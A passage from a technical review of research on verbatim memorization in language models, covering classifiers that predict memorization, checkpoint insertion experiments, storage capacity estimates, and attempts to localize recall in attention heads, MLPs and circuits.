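Guessing would give 50%. For the 1B model, the update features without the loss reached 75.0%, and the combined classifier peaked at 96.1% at step 40,000. For the 6.9B model, loss alone did not match the combined classifier until the end of training. Loss probably works less well in larger models because they also predict unmemorized text well. With so few examples, the differences amount to a small number of passages. At step 10,000, the extra features helped the classifier label eight more passages correctly for the 1B model and 14 more for the 6.9B model.

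These accuracies can't be compared directly with the results for exact recitation, because the two studies used different scales. After 23 million sequences, or 16% of training, the 6.9B model could recite 51% of the passages it would eventually memorize. On a balanced set of passages, a test with that recall and almost no false alarms would be right about 76% of the time. Loss alone did about as well after 7% of training, and the combined classifier did considerably better. This suggests that graded measures can predict memorization earlier, although the studies used different samples of text.

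The classifier's accuracy was already 67–69% in the first 256 steps. Like the early gap in loss, this probably reflects differences in the text itself, so the classifier did not necessarily detect memorization. Those differences can still be useful for prediction, but they might be less useful on a collection of sensitive documents that are all of the same kind.

Because the sample was balanced, the results also do not show how well the classifier would perform on a whole training corpus, where memorized passages are rare. Suppose 1% of 10,000 passages will be memorized, and the classifier is right 90.6% of the time about both memorized and unmemorized passages. It would find about 91 of the 100 memorized passages but also flag about 930 others, so only 9% of its flags would be correct. An engineer who cares mainly about recall might accept that. The true figures could be better or worse,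 because the sample excluded code and repetitive text, and half of its unmemorized passages had more than five copies.

Eichin and colleagues describe the classifier as a proof of concept and say that computing the update features for a whole dataset would be infeasible. This matters less to an engineer who has only a few sensitive passages to check. A more serious obstacle is that they trained the classifier on passages whose outcome they already knew, because they had the finished model. An engineer in the middle of a new run has no such examples, and would have to train the classifier on passages from an older or smaller model and hope it worked on the new one. Eichin and colleagues trained and tested each classifier on passages from the same model. Training one on Pythia 1B and testing it on Pythia 6.9B would be a first step toward finding out whether the method is usable in practice.

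## Do more capable models memorize more easily?

Larger models usually predict text better than smaller ones, and a model predicts better the longer it trains. Size, amount of training and prediction quality therefore tend to rise together, but they could affect memorization in different ways. Extra weights give a model more room to store information, and extra training exposes it to more copies of each passage. A model that predicts better has less of each passage to store, because it can already guess more of it.

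Whether skill at prediction affects memorization matters most for the dispute over how recall works. If a model recalls a passage largely by predicting it as it would any other text, a model that predicts better should memorize more easily. If it instead looks up a complete copy in a dedicated store, its skill at prediction should make little difference. Comparing checkpoints from an ordinary training run can't isolate the effect of this skill, because a later checkpoint has also trained on more copies of the passage.

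### The same passages at different checkpoints

Huang and colleagues solved this problem with their insertion method. They took checkpoints from steps 1,000, 10,000 and 80,000 of Pythia 160M and Pythia 2.8B, and continued training each one on data with new passages inserted at fixed intervals. A passage appeared once every 50,000 examples in some runs and once every 10,000 in others. They expected the 160M model to memorize only some of the passages at the lower rate and most at the higher one. Each run contained 4 to 10 passages, which made up less than 0.04% of the training data. They measured memorization length after 40 exposures for the 160M model and after 20 for the 2.8B model, which could already recite longer stretches by then.

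At both sizes and both rates, models that started from later checkpoints recited longer stretches. When the 160M model started from step 80,000, with a passage every 10,000 examples, it recited about 50 tokens on average. This figure is calculated from a related experiment in the paper's appendix. The measure cannot exceed 64 tokens, so some passages had probably reached the limit, which would hide part of the later checkpoints' advantage.

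The step numbers show only where each run started. At the lower rate, 40 exposures took two million examples, or more than 15,000 updates at the 160M model's batch size. The model from step 1,000 must have become much better at predicting text by the end, so the experiment may understate the difference between a poor model and a good one.

### Is better prediction the cause?

In Pythia's original run, checkpoints differed in learning rate and optimizer state as well as in how well they predicted text. Huang and colleagues removed the first two differences by training every checkpoint of a given model at the same constant learning rate, the one Pythia had used at step 80,000, and starting each with the same optimizer state. Whether that state came from the beginning of training or from just before step 80,000 did not change which checkpoints memorized more. Raising the learning rate increased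 memorization at every checkpoint.

The fixed learning rate also explains an apparent conflict with Lesci and colleagues, who found that Pythia memorized a batch more strongly early in training than late. A late checkpoint may memorize more than an early one at the same learning rate, yet memorize less of each batch during actual training because the learning rate has fallen by then.

Differences in the checkpoints' weights remain a possible confounder. The same learning rate can change one checkpoint's behavior more than another's, depending on the size and arrangement of the weights, and this could affect memorization whether or not the model predicts better. Tuning the learning rate separately for each checkpoint before comparing recall would partly test for this.

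Huang and colleagues define a better model as one with lower perplexity on new text of the kind it was trained on, and they call the later checkpoints "presumably better." This is reasonable for Pythia, but perplexity averages over many abilities. Between steps 1,000 and 80,000, a model improves at grammar, at choosing words that fit a topic and at copying names from earlier in the text. It may also get better at storing text itself. The experiment doesn't show which of these made memorization easier. Chang and colleagues saw no such advantage for facts, so it may be specific to exact wording.

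Three checkpoints are also too few to show a steady trend. The possible early peak that Biderman, Khan and colleagues mention would fall between this experiment's second and third checkpoints.

A more direct test would train two models of the same size for the same number of steps, one on data without computer code. Researchers could then insert new code and new prose into the training of both. Suppose the two models memorized the prose equally well, but the one trained without code needed more exposures to memorize the new code. Differences in size, training time or learning rate could not explain that result.

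### Are shuffled passages easier or harder to memorize?

Tirumala and colleagues' idea that names and numbers identify a passage could be extended into a theory of storage, where rare tokens act as an address that leads the model to the stored text. Huang and colleagues tested this theory with their shuffled passages. Shuffling makes almost every short run of tokens unique, which should give these passages excellent addresses. If a good address were the main thing a model needed to memorize a passage, it should memorize shuffled passages at least as well as ordinary ones.

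On average, the models memorized longer stretches of the ordinary passages. The exception was the 2.8B model from step 10,000, at both insertion rates, which the paper does not explain. The Stanford AI Lab's summary limits the claim to later checkpoints that have fully learned syntax, but this doesn't explain the exception either, since the 2.8B model already showed the usual gap when it started from step 1,000. Each run used so few passages that the exception could be due to the particular ones chosen.

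The result is evidence against addresses being the main limit on memorization, but a model could still use them. A shuffled passage may be easy to identify but much harder to store than an unshuffled one. Tirumala and colleagues' experiment with document numbers and Prashanth and colleagues' regressions suggest that distinctive labels help.

Later checkpoints also memorized longer stretches of the shuffled passages. Better knowledge of grammar cannot explain this, because the shuffled text has no grammar. Huang and colleagues suggest that by training on random-looking strings, such as web addresses, identification codes and the digits of pi, models gradually learn a general way to store arbitrary text.

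The gap between ordinary and shuffled passages was smaller at the higher insertion rate, especially for the 160M model. The group suggests that more frequent exposure may explain this. The 64-token limit could also have contributed, since ordinary passages that had reached it could not improve further, while shuffled ones could.

### The compression argument

Huang and colleagues expected better models to memorize more because these models need fewer bits to encode a passage. A bit is the amount of information in one yes-or-no choice. A token to which the model gives probability $q$ takes $-\log_2 q$ bits to encode, so the cost of a continuation $y$ after a prompt $p$ is

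$$\text{bits}(y \mid p) = -\sum_{t=1}^{\ell} \log_2 q(y_t \mid p, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

A token with a probability of 1/8 takes 3 bits to encode, and one with a probability of 1/4,096 takes 12. The following invented numbers show how this could affect memorization. The last column assumes that the model has stored 180 bits about each passage through repeated exposure.

| Model and text | Bits per token | Bits for 50 tokens | Tokens covered by 180 bits |
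|---|---|---|---|
| Later checkpoint, ordinary text | 3 | 150 | 60 |
| Earlier checkpoint, ordinary text | 4 | 200 | 45 |
| Later checkpoint, shuffled text | 12 | 600 | 15 |

The model has to store only what it cannot already predict. Greedy decoding reduces the amount further, because it always selects a token whose probability exceeds one half. Raising each token's probability only to one half means storing 1 bit less per token, so about 100 bits would be enough for the ordinary passage and 550 for the shuffled one.

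This argument explains why later checkpoints memorize more ordinary text and why shuffled text is harder to memorize, but not why later checkpoints also did better on shuffled text. Better prediction hardly reduces the number of bits needed to store a random token order, and a model that strongly favors normal word order might even assign shuffled text a lower probability. To explain this result, we would also have to assume that later checkpoints store more bits per exposure.

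The length of recited text is a poor measure of how much a model has stored, because a model could learn more bits about a shuffled passage than about an ordinary one and still recite fewer of its tokens. During training, perplexity fell faster on the shuffled passages that the models memorized than on ordinary passages. The shuffled passages started with much higher perplexity, so the models had more to learn about them.

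*Understanding Memorization in Large Language Models*, a master's thesis by Álvarez Lucendo, disputes the role of information content. It proposes that the speed of memorization depends on how hard it is to work out the next token from the context. Shuffled passages do not separate the two explanations, because they have high information content and also make the next token hard to work out. For example, a comma may occur ten times in a shuffled passage with a different token after it each time. A better test would be a random sequence in which no token occurs twice. Its information content would be high, but each token would uniquely identify the next. The model should memorize this sequence slowly if the compression account is right, and quickly if the thesis is right.

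### How much can a model store?

Under the compression argument, the amount of information a model can hold might limit how much it memorizes. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) measured this limit in *How much do language models memorize?* by training models on random sequences, which contain no patterns to generalize from. Each sequence had 64 tokens chosen from a vocabulary of 2,048, so it contained $64 \times \log_2 2048 = 704$ bits. After training, they calculated how many bits the model still needed to encode each sequence and counted the reduction from 704 as memorized information. For example, if the model gave each correct token a probability of one half, it would still need 64 bits and would have memorized 640.

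In experiments on models with about 100,000 to 20 million parameters, the total memorized rose with the size of the dataset until it plateaued at roughly 3.6 bits per parameter. This is a lower bound on capacity, since training may not find the most efficient way to use the weights. Storing each weight in 32 bits instead of 16 raised the average capacity only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter, so the models used little of the extra precision for storage.

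Other experiments give different estimates of capacity per parameter. *Physics of Language Models* (2024) reports about 2 bits of knowledge per parameter when models see each fact 1,000 times. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports 0.78 bits per parameter for another family of transformers that memorized random labels. Capacity rises roughly in proportion to the number of parameters within each family, but the number of bits per parameter depends on the model, the data and the training.

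At 3.6 bits per parameter, Pythia 160M could hold about 580 million bits, enough for nearly a million of the invented shuffled passages. Lack of capacity therefore cannot explain why it failed to recite a handful of inserted passages in full. The limit is more likely how much the model stores from each exposure and keeps while it trains on other text. Morris and colleagues trained each model for a million steps with 2,048 sequences per step, so a model trained on a dataset of a million sequences saw each one about 2,000 times. Huang and colleagues measured recall after 20 or 40 exposures.

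Total capacity matters more for the training corpus as a whole. By the same estimate, Pythia 12B could hold about 43 billion bits, but it trained on 300 billion tokens. That is about 0.14 bits per token, even if the model used all its weights to store exact text, so it can memorize only a small part of a corpus this varied.

Morris and colleagues also trained models on real text, where they had to separate memorization from general ability. They compared the model under study with a reference model trained on much more data. Their definition for a passage $x$ simplifies to

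$$\text{mem}(x) = \max\left(0,\ \log_2 \frac{p_{\text{model}}(x)}{p_{\text{reference}}(x)}\right)$$

If the model encodes a passage in 120 bits and the reference needs 200, the model has memorized 80 bits about it. Larger models memorized more of each passage, while larger training sets reduced the amount memorized per passage. Once the dataset exceeded a model's capacity, the model began to predict new text better, and the researchers suggest that it had to share information between passages to save space. With enough deduplicated text, models reproduced training passages no more often than passages outside the training set. Every passage occurred equally often in these experiments, so the result does not apply to the heavily repeated text that makes up most of what Pythia can reproduce verbatim.

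### Why efficient storage does not require shared circuits

Even if the compression argument is correct, recall could use different circuits from ordinary prediction. For example, a language model could have a general network that predicts every token and a separate table of corrections that overrides it only where it would get a memorized passage wrong. A better general network would make fewer mistakes, so each passage would need fewer entries and the table could hold more passages. Ordinary text would also need fewer entries than shuffled text. Yet deleting the table would remove the memorized passages without affecting the general network.

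The main results of the checkpoint experiment therefore fit both this design and one in which the same weights do both jobs. They are harder to reconcile with a store of complete copies, because a copy of an ordinary passage would take as much space as a copy of a shuffled one. Testing whether the corrections have their own weights requires interventions inside the network.

### How memorization grows with model size

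Models of different sizes can differ in both predictive ability and storage capacity, and either could affect memorization. In Huang and colleagues' experiment, the 2.8B model memorized longer stretches than the 160M model with half as many exposures, but their training also differed, so we can't tell how much of the result came from size. The larger model used batches of 40 examples instead of 128, so each inserted passage contributed more to an update. Its learning rate was about a quarter of the smaller model's, which would have had the opposite effect.

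Pythia's original training gives a fairer comparison because all sizes trained on the same data. In the group's sample, the median passage memorized by the 160M model occurred about 40 times per million training sequences, compared with 10 for the 2.8B model and 9 for the 6.9B model. Larger models can therefore memorize rarer text, although most of the change came between 160M and 2.8B. Von Arx and Dieudonné also trained 1-billion-parameter versions of their 3-billion-parameter models under the same conditions. The smaller models did worse on general benchmarks and memorized less. Exact recitation was so rare at this size that the researchers had to compare the models with ROUGE-L, which measures how much of one text appears in the same order in another.

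Chen, Han and Miyao (2026) made the broadest comparison in *A Comparative Analysis of LLM Memorization at Statistical and Internal Levels*. They tested 20 models with 160 million to 32 billion parameters from six families: Pythia, OpenLLaMA, StarCoder and three generations of OLMo. They sampled 300,000 sequences from each source in a family's training data and used the same 32-token test as Biderman, Prashanth and colleagues. Within each family, the share of memorized sequences rose with model size in a nearly straight line on a log-log plot, so each doubling in size multiplied the share by a similar factor.

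For OLMo2, that factor was about 1.2. The 32B model had 32 times as many parameters as the 1B model but memorized only 2.5 times as many of the sampled sequences. If storage space were the only limit, we might expect the number to rise more nearly in proportion to size. The increase also varied greatly with the kind of text, as the counts from the paper's appendix show:

| Source of text | Memorized by OLMo2 1B | Memorized by OLMo2 32B | Increase |
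|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 8,188 | 19,185 | 2.3 times |
| Mathematics | 5,223 | 11,390 | 2.2 times |
| Web pages | 1,217 | 8,958 | 7.4 times |
| Wikipedia | 159 | 2,593 | 16.3 times |
| All 14 sources | 39,219 | 96,284 | 2.5 times |

Chen and colleagues suggest that larger models' better understanding of language helps them memorize prose. The compression argument leads to the same expectation, since better prediction reduces the information needed to store ordinary sentences. But the small model may already have memorized much of the repetitive code, which would leave the larger one less to gain there. Prose also rose as a share of what the Pythia models memorized, from 5.5% at 1B to 8.6% at 12B. These figures are less informative because, for Pythia, the researchers counted mathematics exercises as free text and parliamentary proceedings and emails as structured text.

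Chen, Han and Miyao (2024), in *A Multi-Perspective Analysis of Memorization in Large Language Models*, had earlier inferred from Pythia that memorization approaches a limit, because the number of fully memorized sequences rose more between 70M and 2.8B than between 2.8B and 12B. But the first interval is a 40-fold increase in size and the second only a fourfold one, so we would expect a larger rise over the first even without a limit. The precision and recall figures from Biderman, Prashanth and colleagues show no sign of a limit. They imply that below 2.8B, each tenfold increase in size added about 32% of the 12B model's total, and above 2.8B, about 44%.

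Exact matching may also understate the effect of model size. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* found that counting near copies as well as exact ones raised the estimated risk of extraction more for larger Llama 2 models. On *The Great Gatsby*, the larger models put more of their probability on slightly altered versions of the text, but on Wikipedia articles, the exact wording's share of the probability rose slightly with size.

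Across families, a more capable model does not necessarily memorize more. In the 2026 comparison, StarCoder, which was trained only on code, memorized nearly 10% of the sampled sequences, up to 100 times the rate for the first OLMo models. OLMo3 is more capable than OLMo2 but memorized a smaller share at the same model sizes. Chen and colleagues attribute this to OLMo3's larger training corpus, but the samples also differed. About a quarter of the sequences that OLMo2 7B memorized came from flan, a collection of instructions and answers that apparently has no counterpart in the OLMo3 sample. Testing both families on the same inserted passages, with the same number of exposures, would show whether OLMo3 is less prone to memorize or was trained on less memorable text.

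## Which parts of the network take part in recalling a paragraph?

Researchers try to localize recall, or find the weights, layers or attention heads it depends on, to learn whether memorized passages have their own weights. Some calculate how much a small change in each weight would change the loss on a passage. Others disable a component, or replace its output, and check whether the model still recites the passage. The results differ. Huang and colleagues point out that one group traced memorized text to MLP layers and another to attention heads.

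### Which words in the prefix matter?

Stoehr and colleagues studied one small model, GPT-Neo 125M. They compared the 442 paragraphs it could recite in full with the 12,422 it soon got wrong. They had removed paragraphs containing words such as "license" and "copyright", and those made up mostly of repeated tokens. Even so, the memorized examples they published are boilerplate, including newsletter sign-up forms, a baseball trademark notice and the code of web pages.

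The group replaced one token of the prefix at a time with a random token and let the model continue. In one sign-up form, replacing the word "email", about 20 tokens before the end of the prefix, cut the match with the original text by 45 tokens. A few distinctive words often had effects of this size, even early in the prefix. But on average, tokens near the end mattered most, and replacing a token changed the continuations of memorized paragraphs less than those of non-memorized ones.

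These drops can exaggerate how much the model has lost, because the count stops at the first mismatch. In another sign-up form, an altered prefix made the model write "03" instead of "three actions". This output scores 0, even though the rest of what was published is identical to the memorized text. A large drop therefore shows that a word helps keep the model on the exact wording, but not that the model needs that word to reach the rest of the passage.

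### Where are the gradients?

To look for the weights involved, Stoehr and colleagues calculated the gradient of the loss on the last 50 tokens of each paragraph. They divided each of the 12 layers into 50 components: four weight matrices for each of the 12 heads, and two for the MLP. Each component's score was the largest absolute gradient of any of its weights:

$$\Delta\theta_{l,c} = \max_d \left| \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial \theta_{l,c,d}} \right|$$

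Here $l$ is the layer, $c$ is the component, $d$ runs over the component's weights and $\mathcal{L}$ is the loss.

Gradients were larger overall for non-memorized paragraphs, which is unsurprising because the model predicts them less well. What distinguished memorized paragraphs was the distribution of their gradients over the layers, with relatively more in the lower ones. The following invented numbers show how both can be true:

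| Paragraphs | Lower six layers | Upper six layers | Share in lower layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memorized | 3 | 2 | 60% |
| Non-memorized | 4 | 6 | 40% |

The paper's finding concerns how the gradients of memorized paragraphs are distributed across layers, as the main text and an appendix plot make clear. This is easy to misread because the abstract describes these gradients as larger in the lower layers, while a figure caption associates memorized paragraphs with lower absolute gradients there.

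The appendix also shows that the pattern shifts smoothly as the model reproduces more of a paragraph correctly. We might expect a sharper change if the model used a separate mechanism for fully memorized passages.

### Fine-tuning a thousandth of the weights

A gradient shows which weights could change the loss on a paragraph, so the group next tested whether changing those weights removed recall. They trained the model to minimize

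$$\text{CO} = -\mathcal{L}(x^{M}; \theta) + D_{\text{KL}}(x^{N}; \theta, \theta_0)$$

Minimizing $-\mathcal{L}$ raises the loss on a memorized paragraph $x^M$. The Kullback–Leibler divergence $D_{\text{KL}}$ penalizes changes that affect other text, measured by how far the model's predictions on a batch of non-memorized paragraphs $x^N$ have moved from those of the original weights $\theta_0$.

Stoehr and colleagues tried to remove a model's recall of memorized paragraphs without changing its continuations of other paragraphs. They took ten training steps each time, updating all the weights except embeddings and biases, only the 0.1% with the largest gradients, or a random 0.1%. Updating the high-gradient 0.1% removed the most recall and changed the other continuations the least, while updating the random 0.1% did not work at all. They also tried to replace each memorized continuation with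 one the model had produced from an altered prefix, which was harder than removing it. In both experiments, it was difficult to leave non-memorized paragraphs unchanged.

The random weights are a weak comparison because the group's optimizer, Adam, initially moves every selected weight by about the same amount. Changing the weights with the largest gradients is therefore almost bound to have more effect than changing random ones. A better comparison would use the 0.1% of weights with the largest gradients on non-memorized text. If updating those removed recall just as well, the group's selected weights would be influential in general, not specific to memorized paragraphs.

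### The head that attends to rare words

With this objective, the value matrix of head 2 in layer 1 (the second layer, since numbering starts at 0) had the highest gradient score of any component. An attention head's query and key matrices determine how much attention it gives each earlier token, and its value matrix determines what information it takes from those tokens.

Head 2 attended mainly to words such as "Washington", "Subscribe" and "email", while many other heads in the layer attended more to punctuation and common words. To check this pattern, Stoehr and colleagues ranked the tokens of each prefix by their frequency in the whole set of paragraphs and added up the attention each rank received. For head 2, attention and frequency had a correlation of −0.97. This correlation was computed from totals for up to 50 ranks, so individual tokens probably follow the trend less closely.

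Stoehr and colleagues suggest that the model may compute a signature of a paragraph from its rare words and use it to look up the paragraph in memory. This is a version of the address theory that Huang and colleagues tested with shuffled passages. But Stoehr and colleagues calculated the correlation over all their paragraphs, and the model could recite only about 3% of them, so the head apparently picks out rare words in any text, memorized or not.

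The evidence that recall depends on this head is also indirect, because none of the main experiments disables it on its own. The group also ran interchange interventions, replacing activations at an altered token with those from the original paragraph or the reverse, but these pointed to other components. GPT-Neo may well use head 2 when it recites a paragraph, but these results do not show that the head is necessary.

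### Does finding a component show that it stores the text?

Disabling a component can stop recall even if the component stores none of the text. For example, a model could not recite anything without its input embeddings, which turn each token into a vector, but this doesn't show that the embeddings contain the passages. Conversely, if a model holds the same information in several places, disabling any one of them may have no visible effect. Fine-tuning can also mislead, since it could suppress a passage just by making its first word less likely, without changing the information about the rest.

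Chang, Thomason and Jia (2023) developed two benchmarks in *Do Localization Methods Actually Localize Memorized Data in LLMs?* to test how reliable localization methods are. In the first, they wrote new information into a small, known set of weights and checked whether each method could find those weights. In the second, they used sequences that models had memorized during pretraining. Because nobody knows which weights hold these sequences, they disabled the neurons each method selected and measured how much of the sequence the model lost. They tested two sizes of GPT-2, along with Pythia 2.8B and 6.9B. According to Stoehr and colleagues, the methods included zeroing out weights directly, learning which weights to prune, and ranking weights by gradient.

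As *Mitigating Memorization in LLMs using Activation Steering* (2025) summarizes the outcome, the methods could find neurons that contributed to memorization, but removing them often affected the model's recall of other sequences too. The model might use these neurons for many passages, or the affected sequences might share wording.

Success with planted information shows that a method can find information confined to a few weights, but not that ordinary training confines a passage this way. The sequences were also short ones, such as idioms, web addresses and quotations, and a long paragraph may involve more of the network.

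In *Can Neural Network Memorization Be Localized?*, Maini, Mozer and colleagues (2023) studied memorized training examples in image classifiers. They measured how much these examples contributed to the gradients in each layer, replaced layers with versions from earlier in training, and retrained those layers without the memorized examples. Most layers were redundant for memorization, and those that contributed were generally not the final ones. Memorization often depended on only about five neurons or channels (groups of units that apply one filter across an image), which were scattered through the network.

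A memory can therefore be spread over many layers and still occupy very few neurons. We should not expect the same number for text, because an image's label contains only a few bits, while 50 tokens of ordinary prose might contain 150 bits. Maini and colleagues also designed a training method that confines memorization to a pre-defined set of neurons, which engineers can discard after training. How localized a memory is therefore depends partly on how the network was trained.

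### Are there separate circuits for starting and continuing a passage?

To recite a passage, a model has to begin the memorized wording and then keep to it. In *Understanding Verbatim Memorization in LLMs Through Circuit Discovery*, Lasy, Knees and Woltran (2025) looked for a separate circuit in GPT-Neo 125M for each of these two tasks. A circuit is a small set of connections between components that can reproduce the model's behavior on a task even when all other connections carry information from a different input.

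They began with 4,047 Wikipedia passages that the model could recite exactly. They shortened each prefix until the output no longer resembled the passage, which left the model one token away from the memorized wording. They then paired inputs that led to different behavior, as in these examples from the paper:

| Task | Input at the turning point | Contrasting input |
|---|---|---|
| Starting | A sentence calling someone "a South Korean fencer". The model adds "who", but the memorized text has a full stop. | A similar sentence about a sprinter, after which the model does add a full stop. |
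| Continuing | A sentence calling someone "a Polish weightlifter", followed by the memorized full stop. | The same sentence, followed by the model's own choice, "who". |

By swapping activations between paired inputs, they could find out which connections carried the difference. Testing every connection separately would have been slow, so they estimated the effects from gradients. They looked for the smallest circuit with a faithfulness of at least 85%:

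$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{m - b'}{b - b'}$$

Here $m$ is the circuit's score on the task, and $b$ and $b'$ are the whole model's scores on the two inputs. A value of 1 means the circuit accounts for all of the difference between $b$ and $b'$.

The smallest circuit for starting a passage had 141 connections, or 0.43% of the total, and the smallest for continuing had 14. The starting circuit also worked on the continuing task. When Lasy and colleagues swapped its activations, the model ranked the memorized token first in about 13% of cases, down from 97%. The 14-connection circuit worked less well on the starting task, with a faithfulness of 0.41. They conclude that a circuit that can start recall can also maintain it, but not the other way round. Size explains part of this difference, since a continuing circuit with 141 connections reached 0.73.

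The size of the circuits depends heavily on the measure. The 141-connection result is based on the memorized token's lead over the model's own choice. When Lasy and colleagues used the memorized token's score alone, the starting circuit needed between 1,923 and 3,769 connections. The small circuits also performed poorly when the group replaced activations with zeros or averages instead of activations from a matched input. The group expected this because such replacements give the network values it doesn't normally encounter, but the result still depends on the chosen input pairs.

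The continuing circuit may also have little to do with memory. Its paired inputs differ only in their last token, so the 14 connections might just carry information about whether that token was a full stop or "who". The model would need that information for any sentence. Repeating the experiment on biographies the model has not memorized would show whether the same connections matter for those too.

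This explanation would also fit the results on other kinds of text. On web pages from Common Crawl, swapping activations in the 14 connections cut the share of memorized tokens ranked first from 90.5% to 4.5%. Swapping in the opposite direction, to induce recall, raised the share only from 5.2% to 23.8% (the paper's appendix gives 8.15%). Lasy and colleagues suggest that the circuits may prevent recall simply by promoting other words.

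Lasy and colleagues propose that a model has an easily disrupted trigger circuit and a more diffuse store of text. They offer this partly to explain why their results seem to conflict with those of Stoehr and colleagues, who found memorized passages harder to disturb than other text. Both results may be right, because they rest on different comparisons. Lasy and colleagues compared stopping recall with inducing it, while Stoehr and colleagues compared memorized paragraphs with non-memorized ones. Recall could be easier to stop than to induce and still be harder to disturb than an ordinary continuation. The idea of a trigger and a store remains plausible, but these experiments searched only for a trigger.

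### Lower layers, MLPs and a single head in Pythia

To find where training stores memorized passages in the network, Eichin and colleagues calculated how much each part of Pythia contributed to the sensitivity and alignment measures from their study of forgetting. In the 1B model, memorized passages were most sensitive to weight changes in the lower layers, and the updates from training on those passages were also best aligned with them there. Alignment was highest in the MLPs, at roughly twice the level for control passages. Training on other data also weakened recited passages most in the lowest layers.

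These results suggest that much of the learning happens in the MLPs of the lower layers. But when the group ranked individual weights by how much they had helped lower the loss on memorized passages, most of the top-ranked weights outside the embeddings were in attention layers. The two results are compatible because MLPs contain about two thirds of the weights in each layer, so they could contribute more in total through many small changes even though a few attention weights have the largest individual effects.

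A large contribution during training is not enough to identify where a paragraph is stored. Training changed the input embeddings more than any other part of the network. But when Eichin and colleagues disabled the top-ranked weights, including those in the embeddings, the model lost its ability to predict control text as well as its ability to recall the paragraph.

Eichin and colleagues then disabled attention heads one at a time in the three attention layers with the highest alignment. Disabling most heads had little effect, but without head 0 in layer 0 the model reproduced only 6 of the 64 memorized passages (5 recited and 1 recollected). Loss on the control passages rose by about 0.25, which multiplies perplexity by 1.28. They say that this leaves large parts of the model intact, but the increase is considerable for disabling a single head.

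The exact-match test may exaggerate how selectively disabling the head affects recall. If disabling it made the model choose a wrong token 7% of the time, and the errors were independent, about 10% of 32-token passages would still be recalled exactly, close to the 6 out of 64 observed. Comparing token accuracy on memorized and control passages before and after disabling the head would better show whether it is especially important for memorized text.

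Disabling a single attention head suppressed recall in models with up to 1B parameters, but the same search found no such head in models with 1.4B or more. The number of heads cannot fully explain this difference, since Pythia 410M and Pythia 1.4B both have 384. Eichin and colleagues suggest that larger models have a more refined mechanism with several copies. The search may also have missed an important head, because it covered only three layers.

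Eichin and colleagues compare their result with that of Stoehr and colleagues, who they say fine-tuned a single attention head. Stoehr and colleagues actually fine-tuned 0.1% of the weights, selected from the whole network. Both studies found that attention in the lowest layers matters, but only Eichin and colleagues showed that recall largely fails without one particular head.

### Do different kinds of text use the same heads?

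Chen and colleagues searched much more broadly in their 2026 comparison of model families. They replaced each head's output in turn with the average output of the other heads in its layer, had the model regenerate up to 10,000 memorized passages from each domain, such as Wikipedia or computer code, and measured how much of the text changed. (The printed formula counts tokens that stayed the same, but the discussion treats a higher score as a larger change.)

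They then took the 20% of heads with the largest effects and measured how much these sets overlapped between pairs of passages and between pairs of domains, dividing the number of heads in both sets by the number in either set. Two random sets of this size would overlap by about 11%.

| Model | Overlap between passages in one domain | Overlap between two domains | Heads important in every domain |
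|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 58% | 46% | 1.56% |
| Pythia 12B | 68% | 15% | None |
| OLMo2 1B | 58% | 52% | 4.69% |
| OLMo2 32B | 91% | 21% | 3.12% |
| StarCoder 7B | 97% | 14% | None |

In the larger models, passages from the same domain depended on largely the same attention heads, while passages from different domains shared fewer. Chen and colleagues infer that larger models develop heads dedicated to memorized text from each domain. They also suggest that the few heads important in nearly every domain are essential to memorization itself. In Pythia 12B, only about two of 1,440 heads were important in more than 90% of domains.

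The experiment used only memorized passages, so it cannot show that any of these heads are specific to memorization. A head that tracks open brackets, for example, would matter for memorized code and for code the model has never seen. Running the same test on new passages from each domain would separate heads used only for memorized code from heads used for code in general.

The effect of removing a single head also shrank with model size. Removing a head from layer 0 changed about 15% of the output tokens on average in OLMo1 1B, compared with about 5% in OLMo1 7B. Chen and colleagues attribute this to the larger model having more heads. Consistent with this decline, Eichin and colleagues did not find one decisive head in larger Pythia models, though the number of heads does not explain that result.

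The position of important heads differed between model families. In Pythia 12B and OLMo2 13B, the heads important in many domains were most common in the early-middle layers. Their number then fell steadily in Pythia, while OLMo2 had more of them in later layers as well. Profiles were similar across model sizes within a family and across successive generations of OLMo. StarCoder's profile differed most from the rest. The location of important heads in one small model is therefore a poor guide to their location in other families. We don't know whether these profiles are specific to recall, because Chen and colleagues did not calculate them for unmemorized text.

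All these searches looked only at attention heads, so they could not have found memorized text stored in the MLPs. *Guess or Recall?* (2025) has the same limitation, since it trained image-recognition networks on the attention weights of three Pythia models to locate memorization.

### Can one head matter if memory is distributed?

Both claims can be true if a head helps locate a passage that is stored elsewhere in the network. On this account, a head in a low layer picks up distinctive words from the prefix and adds information about them to the residual stream. MLPs and other heads in later layers use that information to raise the probability of the right tokens. Disabling the low-layer head would stop the model from reciting many passages, even though the head stored none of them.

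The head's position in layer 0 of Pythia supports this account. A head in that layer receives only the embeddings of individual tokens. It can pass on which tokens occurred and roughly how far back, but it cannot recognize a phrase or track its place in a paragraph, so it could not supply 32 tokens in the right order on its own.

Head 2 in GPT-Neo is also probably too small to store the memorized text. It has about 197,000 weights, which could hold about 700,000 bits at Morris and colleagues' estimate of 3.6 bits per parameter. The 4,047 Wikipedia passages that Lasy and colleagues found contain about 200,000 continuation tokens, which would need about 600,000 bits at 3 bits per token. Wikipedia is a small part of the Pile, so the head would run out of space long before it held everything the model can recite. This estimate is rough, because some of the passages share stock wording and would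 take less space.

Chen and colleagues found signs of a similar division of labor between early and later layers. They applied the model's output step to its intermediate layers to see what each would predict. The probabilities of both memorized and unmemorized tokens rose slowly at first and then sharply in the later layers, but memorized tokens reached much higher probabilities before the final layer. When the researchers added noise at the first layer, the later layers corrected some of the disturbance, but less of it for memorized sequences. The researchers suggest that early layers prepare the information for recall and later layers turn it into a prediction. The late rise also occurs with unmemorized text, so at least that stage appears to be part of ordinary prediction.

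A stricter test would replace the important head's weights with those from a checkpoint saved before the model saw a particular passage. If the head contains the passage, the model should no longer recall it but should still recall passages learned before that checkpoint. If the head only reads addresses and already did so at the earlier checkpoint, the replacement should make little difference. Dankers and Titov ran a similar test on a larger scale by replacing layers in their study of memorized labels.

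Even a clear division between address and content would not show whether the network has components used only for recall. A head that picks out rare words could also help a model stay on topic in text it has never seen. The content could occupy a few scattered neurons per passage, like the memorized examples in Maini and colleagues' image classifiers, or consist of small adjustments to thousands of weights that the model also uses for other text. Both kinds of memory would be distributed, but an engineer could remove a passage without much effect on other text only if it were stored in neurons that did little else.

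## Does recall use the same computations as ordinary language modeling?

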